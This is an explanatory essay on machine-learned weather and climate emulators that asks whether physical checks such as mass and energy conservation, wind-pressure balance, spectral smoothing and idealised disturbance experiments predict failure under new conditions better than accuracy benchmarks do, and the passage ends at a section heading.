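# Do physical consistency checks predict out-of-distribution failure better than accuracy benchmarks? The record of machine-learned weather and climate models

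## Weather emulators, accuracy scores and physical checks

A weather emulator is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. Developers train it on decades of past weather, and the trained network produces a ten-day global forecast with a small fraction of the computing power a conventional model needs. The best emulators now match or beat the leading conventional forecasts on standard error scores. Climate emulators work similarly and simulate the atmosphere or ocean over decades or centuries.

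Those accuracy scores come from weather that broadly resembles the training data. Many intended uses fall outside it, such as predicting a heatwave hotter than any on record, modelling an ocean several degrees warmer, or running a simulation for a hundred years without correction. Meteorologists have therefore proposed also testing emulators against physics, for example by checking whether the total mass of the air stays constant. The question is whether such tests give earlier or better warning of failure under new conditions than accuracy scores do.

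Three claims about physical checks are easy to confuse. The easiest to establish is that a check measures something accuracy scores miss. Showing that a poor result on the check predicts a later failure takes more evidence, and so does showing that forcing a model to pass the check prevents the failure.

### How an emulator learns from ERA5

Most current emulators learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, or reanalysis, by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF uses a physical model of the atmosphere to carry information from observed places to unobserved ones, producing what its *Reanalysis* (2026) calls "maps without gaps". *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how the system combines the observations in each 12-hour window with earlier forecasts. ERA5 provides hourly fields back to 1940 on a grid of about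 31 km, with 137 vertical levels.

ERA5 already has physics in it, so a network that imitates it closely picks up a good deal of that physics without containing any equations of motion. It also picks up ERA5's faults. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, compares the windstorm Egon of January 2017 in ERA5 and in its successor, ERA6, whose first data ECMWF expects to publish in late 2027. Instruments recorded a peak gust of 40.6 metres per second, compared with 38.7 in ERA6 and 32.7 in ERA5. An emulator that reproduced ERA5's gusts perfectly would underestimate the peak by about 8 metres per second, yet have zero error when scored against ERA5.

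*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026) describes a fairly typical current setup. Each atmospheric state has 75 numbers at every point of a 721 by 1,440 grid: temperature, humidity, two wind components and geopotential (in effect, the height of a pressure surface) at 13 levels, plus ten fields for the surface, ocean and soil. One state is therefore about 78 million numbers. The network trains on roughly 60,000 states, spaced six hours apart from 1979 to 2019, and 2020 is held out for testing.

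In the simplest version of training, the developer adjusts the network f to make the average of

ℓ( f(x(t)), x(t + 6 h) )

as small as possible over the training period. Here x(t) is the reanalysis state at time t, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between prediction and reference, often the squared difference. Nothing in the expression mentions mass, energy or forces. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, point out that training of this kind rewards any relationship that improves prediction within the training data, whether it is a physical mechanism or a statistical shortcut. Two networks can reach the same error while relying on different relationships. The difference may become visible only when conditions change.

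To forecast further than six hours, the operator feeds the output back in as the next input, computing f(f(x(t))) and so on, in a process called a rollout. A ten-day forecast takes 40 applications of the network, and a century takes about 146,000. After the first step, the input is the emulator's own output, including its errors, rather than a reanalysis state. Developers try to prepare the network for this. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), for instance, describes a final stage of training over eight successive steps, which exposes the network to two days of its own output.

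### Physics-based, learned and hybrid models

A physics-based model such as ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) solves the equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air on a grid. It calculates the forecast in short time steps. The version that ECMWF contributed to a recent international comparison used 450-second steps, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 of them. The physics is still incomplete because individual clouds are too small for the grid. Modellers approximate their effect with formulas, called parameterisations, that are based partly on data.

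"Hybrid" has two meanings. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, keeps a conventional solver for the large-scale equations and uses a neural network for the effects of everything too small for the grid. The solver is differentiable, so the developers can train the network through it on whole stretches of simulated weather. Weather services mostly use the word for a complete physics-based model that is nudged towards an emulator's forecast. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparison under the World Meteorological Organization to which 11 institutions have contributed forecasts. Its hybrids are of this second kind. The operators continually nudge them on scales larger than about 2,000 km, while the physics generates the smaller scales freely.

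### Why squared error rewards blurring

The usual accuracy score for a single forecast is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ )

where fᵢ is the forecast at grid point i, yᵢ is the reference value, and wᵢ is the area of the grid cell. Lower is better. An accuracy benchmark averages this over many ordinary cases.

Suppose a storm will strike tomorrow at either of two towns, A or B, with equal probability. Where it strikes the wind will be 20 metres per second, and the other town will be calm. A forecaster who must issue one map has these options, among others:

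| Forecast | Wind at A and B (m/s) | Mean squared error if the storm hits A | If it hits B | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm at A | 20, 0 | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| No storm | 0, 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| The average | 10, 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average has half the expected squared error of the others, though it describes a day that cannot happen, with a breeze in both towns and a storm in neither. A forecast of no storm scores the same as a forecast of a storm in one town, because a misplaced storm counts as an error twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

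The result is general. For any uncertain quantity y and any single forecast f,

expected (f − y)² = variance of y + (f − mean of y)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the remaining term is zero when f equals the mean. A network that minimises squared error therefore learns to output the average of the possible futures. As the futures spread apart with lead time, their average gets smoother.

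In WP-MIP, the China Meteorological Administration's emulator had the lowest error of all the emulators beyond day 7 for temperature in the middle troposphere. By day 10 it had also lost wind energy on scales as large as 8,000 km. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues think the likely cause is training that minimised error out to day 10. The German weather service's emulator, which was trained on single three-hour steps, kept the most small-scale activity of the group, but its errors grew faster. The emulator with the lower error was therefore the less realistic of the two, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training method because the German emulator's finer grid and training data account for some of its extra detail.

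Smoothing matters most to people who need forecasts of extremes. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compares six emulators with three physics-based systems at 10 to 15 days ahead. The emulators generally had lower error but systematically underestimated local heat extremes. ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, caught a larger share of those extremes than any emulator. One emulator, ECMWF's AIFS, combined competitive error with a realistic amount of fine detail, so the trade-off between low error and detail is not inevitable.

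A better remedy is to stop asking for a single map. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period that together express the uncertainty, and the usual score for it is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, y is what happened, and E denotes an average over draws. The score is the average distance between the draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. For a single forecast, it reduces to the absolute error. In the two-town example, an ensemble with half its members placing the storm at A and half at B scores 10 − 5 = 5 at each town, while the blurred forecast scores 10. CRPS thus removes the incentive to blur. Several recent emulators use it in training, so complaints about smoothing in older single-forecast emulators do not necessarily apply to them.

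CRPS is usually computed point by point, so it cannot detect when the forecasts at different points do not fit together. For example, if a separate coin toss sets each town's weather in an ensemble, a quarter of the members have two storms and a quarter have none, yet the ensemble's score at each town is still exactly 5. Physical checks are roughly meant to catch this kind of error.

### Four kinds of new condition

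"Out-of-distribution" means outside the range or combination of conditions in the training data. Such conditions can have little in common, so an emulator may work in some and fail in others.

The most familiar out-of-distribution case is an event stronger than any in training, such as a cyclone deeper than any in ERA5, for which the network has to extrapolate.

An event that is new to one region but has precedents elsewhere is a milder case. Temperatures of 40°C, for example, are ordinary in Baghdad but had never occurred in Britain before July 2022. Whether an emulator can apply patterns learned in one place to another depends on how strongly it ties them to particular locations.

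When external forcing changes, such as through more carbon dioxide or a different distribution of sunlight, individual values may all still fall within the range seen in training. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained ocean emulators on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate and then drove them with surface conditions from a simulation of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit gave the seasons a different strength and timing. At most 0.01 percent of the temperature or salinity values in any region lay outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7 percent in a simulation around the time when carbon dioxide had doubled. Subel and Zanna therefore call their test out-of-sample and reserve "out-of-distribution" for the warming case. The emulators reproduced the large-scale pattern of change near the surface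 but underestimated its size, and they failed to reproduce the slow evolution of the deep ocean. Squared error was a poor guide to the emulators' response, since convergence on the usual scores in the training climate did not guarantee a better response to the new one.

The last kind can occur without any change in the world. In a long rollout, an emulator takes its own output as input, and these states can drift away from anything in the training data. After a week of smoothing, for example, its input may be blurrier than any state in ERA5. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two demands on a climate emulator. Stability means that small errors do not compound until the run diverges, and robustness means that the emulator stays reliable when the climate changes. A century-long simulation of a warmer world tests both at once,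 so it is hard to tell what went wrong when the output is bad.

### Five families of check

NSF NCAR, the American national centre for atmospheric research, warns that average error can mislead. It also asks whether an AI model conserves mass, energy and moisture, and whether it works in out-of-sample conditions. The checks in use fall into five types.

- A conservation check adds up the air, water or energy over the whole globe and looks for gains or losses that have no physical source.
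- A balance check compares fields that physics ties together, such as wind and pressure.
- A spectral check compares the amount of variation at each spatial scale with the amount in the real atmosphere, and so detects smoothing or artificial noise.
- A response test changes an input, such as the temperature of the ocean, and asks whether the model reacts as physics says it should.
- A stability test asks whether small errors grow or die out when the model runs on its own output.

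Anyone with an archive of ordinary forecasts can compute the first three. A response test requires a new run with an altered input. If a researcher warms the ocean by four degrees and the emulator reacts wrongly, the test has detected a failure under new conditions, but it has predicted one only if the result also helps show how the emulator would behave under some other condition the researcher hasn't tried.

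### What it takes to predict failure

A physical check can predict failure better than accuracy does only if it meets three conditions. Researchers must run it before the shift, on the kind of data available then. Its results must separate the models that later fail from those that do not. And it must add information to the accuracy score, since a check that ranks models in the same order as RMSE is redundant.

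Much of the published evidence addresses only the weaker claim that physical checks measure something different from accuracy scores. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physical measures with RMSE across a year of daily forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an emulator from Huawei. RMSE accounted for at most 21 percent of the variation in any of the measures. This is good evidence for the weaker claim, but it comes from one model in one ordinary year. A weak correlation also doesn't show that the checks are informative, because random numbers would correlate weakly with RMSE too.

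Stanley-Clamp and colleagues come closer to the right experiment. They took up to 200 designs for small neural networks that estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, pressure-surface height and atmospheric moisture. They trained each design on the cool season and tested it on the warm season, then separately trained it on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. Designs with low error in the seasonal test also tended to have low error in the 2019–2025 test, and the relation was statistically significant in three of four regions. It became unreliable where the climate shift was too weak, compared with the seasonal shift, to distinguish the designs.

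That is a real prediction across many models, with some reservations. The seasonal test used cool months from all years, including recent ones, so strictly it did not come before the shift. The correlation also does not by itself show that the test adds to what ordinary accuracy predicts, because designs that do well on familiar months may also do well on both tests. And because the seasonal test is itself an accuracy score, taken under a deliberate shift, the result supports stress-testing more than it supports physical checks.

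A warmer climate may be harder for any model to predict, so a rise in error need not mean that the emulator has failed. To account for this, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divide the error of a model trained on other conditions by the error of the same kind of model trained on the test conditions. If these errors are 3 and 2, the ratio is 1.5, and only the excess over 1 is attributed to the change in conditions.

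A check can go wrong in two ways. It gives a false alarm when it flags a model that goes on to perform well. For example, Kasteleyn and colleagues measured a slight loss of water and energy in the IFS over ten days. They regard this as expected in a system that ECMWF tunes for short- to medium-range accuracy, and nobody takes it as a sign that the forecasts are about to fail. A check gives false reassurance when a model passes it and then fails. An emulator of a gently swinging, frictionless pendulum, for instance, could run through the correct positions and speeds at twice the proper rate. Every state would have exactly the right energy, but after a quarter of a swing cycle the real weight would be at the bottom and the emulated one at the far end. Lassen and colleagues prove more generally that each additional physical law narrows the set of behaviours that pass, but that the set may still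 contain behaviour far from the truth unless the laws fully determine the dynamics.

When a comparison includes only a few emulators, a worthless check can appear to predict failure by chance. If two of five emulators later fail, a check that ranks the five at random has a one in ten chance of putting those two at the bottom. With nine independent random checks, the chance that at least one does so is 61 percent. With 20 emulators and five failures, the chance that a single random check puts all five at the bottom is one in 15,504. Most comparisons of weather emulators are closer in size to the first case, and the emulators they include are related. All six emulators in WP-MIP minimise squared error, five of them train on ERA5, and three adapt Google DeepMind's GraphCast design. If those three share a weakness, their failures should count as closer to one observation than to three.

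Climate scientists have relied on the same assumption before, that present behaviour reveals behaviour under conditions nobody has observed. An emergent constraint is a feature of the present climate that varies from one climate model to another and correlates with how strongly the models respond to future warming. Researchers measure the feature in the real world and use the correlation to infer the real response. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, tested 11 published constraints on the warming from doubled carbon dioxide against the next generation of climate models. Nearly all became weaker, many of them much weaker, and the ranges they implied widened by 51 percent on average. Changes in how the newer models handle clouds probably explain much of this, though chance correlations in small ensembles may account for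 some.

A constraint based on snowmelt has held up through three generations of models. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) describes how melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and speeds up the warming. This happens every spring and will happen as the climate warms, so a model that gets the spring effect wrong is likely to get the future effect wrong too. Here the check and the outcome depend on the same process. A wind field out of balance with the pressure may be connected to a badly forecast cyclone in a similar way, but it is much harder to see how a gradual loss of air mass would be connected to a missed heat record.

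## Five forecast models measured for conservation, smoothing and balance

Meteorologists have linked unrealistic wind fields to poor storm forecasts since emulators began to match conventional forecasts. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 and with ECMWF's physics-based IFS. Pangu-Weather had too little energy at scales below about 500 to 700 km, and most of the loss came in the first 24 hours of a forecast. Its winds implied vertical air motion about 40 percent weaker than in forecasts from ERA5's physical model. Five and a half days ahead, it predicted a central pressure of 986 hectopascals (hPa) for Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, while the IFS predicted 957 and the real storm reached 944. Bonavita thought such a weak typhoon was to be expected given the emulator's loss of small-scale energy.

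Bonavita studied one emulator, and the figure for vertical motion comes from a few days in September 2023. Kasteleyn and colleagues built PhysMetrics.Weather to run such checks on many models in the same way. They applied nine measures to five models, using ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. The forecasts come from the public *WeatherBench 2* archive (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), and ERA5 is the reference.

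Three of the five models are pure emulators that were trained to forecast different lengths of time ahead. Pangu-Weather chains networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. GraphCast was trained on rollouts of up to three days. FuXi has one network for the first five days and another for days five to ten. The other two models are NeuralGCM, the hybrid with a conventional solver, and HRES, the single high-resolution forecast that ECMWF makes with the IFS on a 9 km grid.

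### Mass and energy

Dry air has no significant source or sink over ten days, so its total mass should stay constant. Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, which gives the mass of dry air as

M = Σ A (pₛ/g − W)

where A is the area of a grid cell, pₛ the surface pressure, g the acceleration of gravity and W the water vapour in the column. Kasteleyn and colleagues fit a straight line to M over the forecast and report its slope as a percentage of the starting mass per day. Any clear slope means that the model is creating or destroying air.

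The total energy is

E = (1/g) Σ A ∫ (cₚT + Φₛ + Lq + ½(u² + v²)) dp

with the integral running from the top of the atmosphere down to the surface. The terms are heat (T is temperature), the gravitational energy due to the height of the ground, the latent heat in water vapour (q is humidity), and the kinetic energy of the wind. Energy and water do enter and leave the real atmosphere. For these two quantities the score is therefore the model's trend minus ERA5's trend over the same days.

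| Drift over ten days (% per day) | HRES | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 |
| Water | −0.1014 | +0.0183 | −0.2703 | +0.1849 |
| Total energy | −0.0101 | +0.0029 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 |

FuXi is missing because the archive has no humidity for it.

The drifts in dry air mass are tiny. GraphCast's is 0.03 percent in ten days, or about 0.3 hPa of global mean surface pressure, which hardly matters to a ten-day forecast. At that rate the drift would reach 11 hPa in a year, though ten days of data can't show whether the rate would hold.

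The energy row makes it hard to read the table as a ranking. HRES, which solves the equations of motion, loses energy more than four times as fast as GraphCast, which contains no such equations. GraphCast also does slightly better than NeuralGCM. This is probably partly because GraphCast's errors cancel. Latent heat makes up roughly 2 percent of the atmosphere's total energy, so the water that GraphCast adds should raise the total by about 0.004 percent a day. Since the total falls, the other terms must be losing about 0.006 percent a day. In a global sum, these cancelling errors look the same as proper energy conservation.

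NeuralGCM's good result for dry air is very weak evidence that the model conserves it. The archive contains no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's. Surface pressure determines all but about a quarter of one percent of the calculated dry-air mass, so the calculation mostly measures the mass of ERA5's atmosphere. They acknowledge that this is no longer a closed test of the model. To defend the substitution, they gave HRES the surface pressure of the ECMWF analysis (the best estimate of the actual state, from which HRES starts) and found that its ten-day drift barely changed. But HRES hardly drifts anyway, so this trial couldn't reveal that the substitution would hide drift in a model that had it.

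ERA5 is also an imperfect standard. Each time ECMWF corrects the reanalysis towards new observations, it adds or removes some water and energy without a physical cause, so ERA5's budgets do not close. A score of zero therefore means that a model matches ERA5's trend, including these artefacts. They seem to matter little over ten days, since using the ECMWF analysis as the reference instead changes GraphCast's water drift only from +0.1849 to +0.1844. But they matter a good deal over 12 hours, where the same change raises Pangu-Weather's water drift from +0.06 to +0.21.

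### Smoothing

To measure smoothing, Kasteleyn and colleagues split the wind about 5.5 km above sea level into waves of different lengths. The wavenumber k counts the waves that fit around the globe, so k = 40 corresponds to about 1,000 km. For each k they compute

R(k) = wind energy in the forecast / wind energy in ERA5

The effective resolution is the wavelength at which R drops below one half and stays there for five consecutive wavenumbers. In kilometres, the results are:

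| | 12 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 111.5 | 111.5 | 111.5 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

By day ten, FuXi has lost more than half the wind energy at wavelengths of about 3,000 km, the scale of a large mid-latitude weather system. All three pure emulators store their output on a grid with points about 28 km apart.

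The constant values for HRES and NeuralGCM are the smallest wavelengths the calculation covers on their grids. They mean that R never fell below one half for long, and no model on those grids could score better. At 12 hours, Pangu-Weather retains finer detail than NeuralGCM's coarser grid can represent.

The exact numbers depend on choices in the method. A second calculation in the same paper, with the same stated settings, puts GraphCast at 1,251 km and FuXi at 3,639 km. The five models rank in the same order at day ten with a cut-off for R of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but at 0.9 NeuralGCM (2,502 km) ranks behind Pangu-Weather (1,668 km). Kasteleyn and colleagues reject the 0.9 cut-off partly because it makes NeuralGCM look worse than they believe it is. This reasoning is a little circular, since the check is supposed to provide independent evidence about which models are realistic.

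Much of the difference between the emulators probably comes from their training. *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (Selz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) finds that an ideally trained emulator approximately follows the mean of the possible futures over the lead times in its training objective. This fits the table fairly well. Pangu-Weather was never trained beyond 24 hours and hardly gets blurrier between days five and ten, while GraphCast was trained to three days and is blurrier. FuXi deteriorates suddenly after it switches to its second network.

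*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much an emulator should smooth each scale to minimise squared error. The best amplitude, relative to the real waves, equals the correlation between forecast and reality at that scale. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast shrinks the waves to 60 percent of their true height, which leaves 36 percent of their energy. Half the energy remains at a correlation of about 0.71. For an emulator that smooths optimally, the effective resolution in the table is therefore roughly the scale at which its correlation with the real weather drops below 0.71, and would add little information to a scale-by-scale accuracy score.

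Subich and colleagues changed the training objective so that it no longer rewarded GraphCast for shrinking waves, then retrained the model briefly, for about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. This changed the effective resolution of five-day forecasts from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures describe different faults, because the original had lost a quarter of its energy at 1,250 km, while the retrained version begins to have too much at 160 km. The results for tropical cyclones from June to September 2022 are more useful. The original GraphCast made the cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained version made them about as strong as in the ECMWF data used to start the forecasts, and placed them as well as the original did.

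This is better evidence than a correlation between models, because the network's design and the training data stayed the same. It shows that smoothing weakens forecast cyclones and that removing it helps. But the storms came from an ordinary season, and Subich and colleagues say they have not shown better behaviour out of distribution.

Fixing one physical fault does not necessarily fix another. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of FuXi modified to conserve mass and energy. The modified model smoothed as much as before.

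Several newer emulators generate ensembles and smooth their forecasts less. In *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation over the South Asian monsoon, Google DeepMind's GenCast almost exactly matches ERA5's distribution of wind energy across scales, while nearly all the other emulators fall short. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that FourCastNet 3 follows ERA5 at every scale in surface wind and pressure. FGN, a later Google DeepMind model, has more small-scale energy than its reference, and the excess in pressure grows with lead time. A check for missing energy alone would therefore not detect FGN's fault.

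### Balance between wind, pressure and temperature

Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the effect of the Earth's rotation offsets the push from high pressure to low. The wind that would balance exactly is the geostrophic wind:

u_g = −(1/(f a)) ∂Φ/∂φ

v_g = (1/(f a cos φ)) ∂Φ/∂λ

Here u_g and v_g are the eastward and northward parts of the geostrophic wind, Φ is geopotential, φ latitude, λ longitude, a the Earth's radius, and f the Coriolis parameter, which is proportional to the sine of latitude. Kasteleyn and colleagues take the root mean square difference between the forecast wind and the geostrophic wind, then subtract the same quantity for ERA5. Real winds depart from balance, especially around storms, so a realistic model should depart about as much as ERA5 does and score near zero. The check can detect a deep low without the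 winds that should surround it.

FuXi fails the balance check badly. Its excess imbalance grows from 4.9 metres per second at 12 hours to 16.7 at five days and 28.8 at ten days. The ten-day figure is 2.1 for GraphCast, 1.8 for Pangu-Weather, 0.2 for HRES and −0.5 for NeuralGCM.

Very small ripples in the pressure field could produce an error of this size, because the geostrophic wind depends on the slope of Φ and short waves are steep for their height. At 45 degrees latitude, a ripple that raises and lowers a pressure surface by one metre over a wavelength of 100 km implies a wind of about 6 metres per second. One metre is negligible in a score for the height of that surface, where errors after several days reach tens of metres. *WeatherBench 2* finds that emulators tend to gain small-scale energy in geopotential as the forecast goes on, while losing it in other fields. Nobody has confirmed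 that this happens in FuXi, but it would explain how a model can have such poor balance and a good accuracy score. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that FuXi's geopotential error is competitive at several lead times, even though its total wind energy drifts severely.

The hydrostatic check is vertical. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the distance between two pressure surfaces depends on the temperature between them. The mismatch is

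ε = | (Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀) − R_d T_v ln(850/500) |

where the subscripts are pressures in hPa, R_d is the gas constant for dry air, and T_v is the layer's mean temperature with a small correction for moisture. A model that warms a layer without thickening it will show a large mismatch. The score is again the root mean square minus ERA5's.

All five models score below zero, meaning their forecasts are better balanced than ERA5. At ten days the scores in m²/s² are −1.7 for HRES, −11.9 for NeuralGCM, −12.3 for Pangu-Weather, −19.5 for GraphCast and −33.6 for FuXi. These differences are small, equivalent to about 0.2°C for FuXi and less for the rest. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect that smoothing is the cause, since a blurred atmosphere has fewer sharp features to put it out of balance. If they had ranked the models only by low imbalance, FuXi would have come first.

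Even after subtracting ERA5's own mismatch, the result is hard to interpret. Most of that mismatch comes from interpolation between levels and from the correction towards observations, so a model could score below zero just by leaving out those artefacts. NeuralGCM also scores almost the same as Pangu-Weather, although NeuralGCM's wind spectrum shows far less smoothing.

The geostrophic check has a different weakness. Kasteleyn and colleagues find slightly too much unbalanced wind in Pangu-Weather and conclude that it follows the reference, whereas Bonavita found too little in the same model, with a shortage that grew with lead time. The two studies used different measures. Bonavita averaged the strength of the unbalanced wind poleward of 20 degrees over three days. The later study squares the differences, which gives extra weight to large local values, and starts at 10 degrees, where noise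 in the pressure field creates about twice as much spurious wind as at 20. This noise may be masking the shortage Bonavita measured, in which case Pangu-Weather nearly passes the check partly by luck.

### What the correlation with RMSE can establish

No physical measure explains more than 21 percent of the variation in RMSE. The overlap is largest between five-day temperature errors and a measure of the shape of the wind spectrum, whose rank correlation of 0.49 is not negligible. The geostrophic measure never explains more than 5 percent, and several others explain almost nothing.

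The calculation uses only Pangu-Weather's forecasts, so it tests only whether that emulator's physics is worse on days when its forecast is worse. Someone choosing between emulators needs to know whether models with worse physics fail more often, and the answer to that could be quite different. Measuring one adult every day for a year would show no correlation between height and weight, because the person's height hardly changes, even though taller people tend to weigh more than shorter ones.

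The calculation also includes no failures under new conditions. The two-year rollouts in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough comparison. GraphCast and FuXi blew up in these rollouts, and Pangu-Weather never did. Pangu-Weather also has the best effective resolution of the three at ten days, but a random ranking would put it first one time in three, and its total energy drifts far more than GraphCast's.

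### A check that learns what to look for

Each of these measures is designed to detect a fault that someone anticipated. To test fixed measures on other faults, Elberkennou, Demler and colleagues (2026), in *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot*, damaged ERA5 maps of surface temperature, wind and pressure in five ways: blurring, a fine checkerboard pattern, small-scale noise, joining mismatched hemispheres, and combining realistic fields that do not belong together. Each of the four measures of realism they applied missed at least one kind of damage. The spectral measure caught the blurring, the checkerboard and the noise, but missed both kinds of mismatch because every piece of those maps had a normal spectrum. *WeatherBench 2* had already warned that a matching spectrum is necessary for realism but not sufficient.

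Their alternative is a small neural network, which they call a critic, that learns to tell real maps from forecast ones. If v is the network's log-odds that a map is real, the score is

S = average of (1 − v) over forecasts − average of exp(−v) over real maps

With a perfect critic, S equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are the same. The critic detected all five kinds of damage and ranked their severity correctly. On real forecasts, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi became less realistic with lead time, while HRES stayed level. SWIFT, a generative emulator, also stayed level, so this decline is not inevitable in a learned model.

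The comparison somewhat favored the critic, which was trained on examples of each kind of damage and then tested on other days, while the fixed measures had no such training. Elberkennou and colleagues also left out conservation and balance checks. A geostrophic check would presumably detect wind from one day combined with pressure from another.

The larger difficulty for predicting failure is that the critic needs real maps from the conditions under test, and none exist for a climate four degrees warmer. *A Turing test for physicality in AI weather models* (Engelke, Gnecco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that might avoid this problem. It runs several trained emulators on the same state and treats strong disagreement as a sign that the state is unphysical. The test works on the Lorenz system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. It may be harder to apply to weather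 emulators, because most learned from ERA5 and could agree on the same mistake.

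## Tests of dynamics: idealised disturbances, error growth and learned relationships

Conservation and balance checks examine forecast maps singly, or compare a total at the start of a forecast with the total later on. A model can do well on them and still move from one state to the next in the wrong way. Lassen and colleagues illustrate this with an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, whose state consists of a position q and a momentum p. In suitable units the true equations are

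dq/dt = p

dp/dt = −q

and the energy is ½(q² + p²). From q = 1 and p = 0, the state travels around a circle of radius 1 in the plane of q and p, and each lap takes 2π, or about 6.28, units of time. Here it is beside two imitations, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| | Equations | Energy | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True oscillator | dq/dt = p, dp/dt = −q | constant | 6.28 |
| Fast imitation | dq/dt = 1.1p, dp/dt = −1.1q | constant | 5.71 |
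| Damped imitation | dq/dt = p − 0.01q, dp/dt = −q − 0.01p | falls 12% per cycle | 6.28 |

The fast imitation has the same fault as the pendulum emulator that swung at the wrong rate. Its energy is always right, but it is half a cycle ahead after five true cycles. A timing test would catch this error but miss the damped imitation, which an energy check would catch.

A conserved quantity confines a system's state to a path or surface but does not determine how fast the state moves along it. In a system of n variables, even n − 1 independent conserved quantities leave the speed undetermined. An ordinary accuracy score would soon show that the oscillator runs too fast. It is less certain to reveal such an error in an atmospheric model, because every forecast departs from the real weather within a few weeks, even if its dynamics are right.

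### Disturbances unlike the training data

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, put Pangu-Weather through four experiments whose outcomes meteorologists already know from theory and observation. They started from the average state of the atmosphere in winter or late summer, which is smoother than any single state in the training data, and added a disturbance confined to one region. Pangu-Weather changes even an undisturbed average state, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

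x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is Pangu-Weather, x̄ is the average state, and f is a constant forcing such as heating. Without a disturbance the right-hand side equals x̄, so any change comes from the disturbance. In all four experiments, the effects spread outward from the source. Hakim and Masanam had expected Pangu-Weather to respond all over the globe at once, since nothing in its training prevents that.

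The hardest experiment started from an unrealistic-looking state, with a 100-metre dip in the height of the 500 hPa surface but no wind around it and no matching change in temperature. In the real atmosphere, air would flow into the low and turn until it reached geostrophic balance, blowing along the height contours. After one hour, Pangu-Weather produced winds of about 5 metres per second converging on the low. By three hours the winds had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. By six hours they were nearly parallel to the contours, and the low had filled to a depth of 58 metres. This timing is plausible, since the Earth's rotation turns the swing of a free pendulum through a quarter circle in about nine hours at that latitude. With the low on the equator, where this turning effect vanishes, the wind blew straight towards the centre and turned more slowly.

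The other experiments used more familiar weather:

- Heating the tropical air by 0.1°C a day set off a chain of waves in both hemispheres, with larger waves in the winter one.
- A trough at the western end of the North Pacific storm track produced a surface cyclone to its east within two days. Under summer conditions the cyclones were much weaker.
- Low-pressure systems over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hPa below normal. One that had intensified rapidly died away when the experimenters set the humidity to zero.

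This is fairly good evidence that Pangu-Weather did more than memorise past weather maps, particularly because Hakim and Masanam had predicted the opposite. The agreement is only qualitative, though. They did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so we cannot tell whether the tropical heating should have changed the 500 hPa height by over 100 metres after 20 days, as it did. They also derived the trough and the hurricane seeds from statistical patterns in ERA5, so those disturbances are closer to the emulator's training data than the windless low is.

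The emulator that passed the hurricane experiment also made Typhoon Doksuri far too weak in Bonavita's comparison. The experiment tested whether a storm would grow, not how deep it would get, which was the error in the Doksuri forecast. Because the experiment covered only one emulator, its results can't show whether models that do poorly on such experiments are the ones that fail later.

A model may also pass for fast processes but not for slow ones. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) tested NeuralGCM and ACE2, a climate emulator, on interactions between waves and the prevailing winds. Both matched or outperformed physics-based models on processes lasting days to weeks. They and the physics-based models all had trouble with slower processes, such as the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds high above the equator reverse roughly every 14 months.

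### Inserting true values partway through a run

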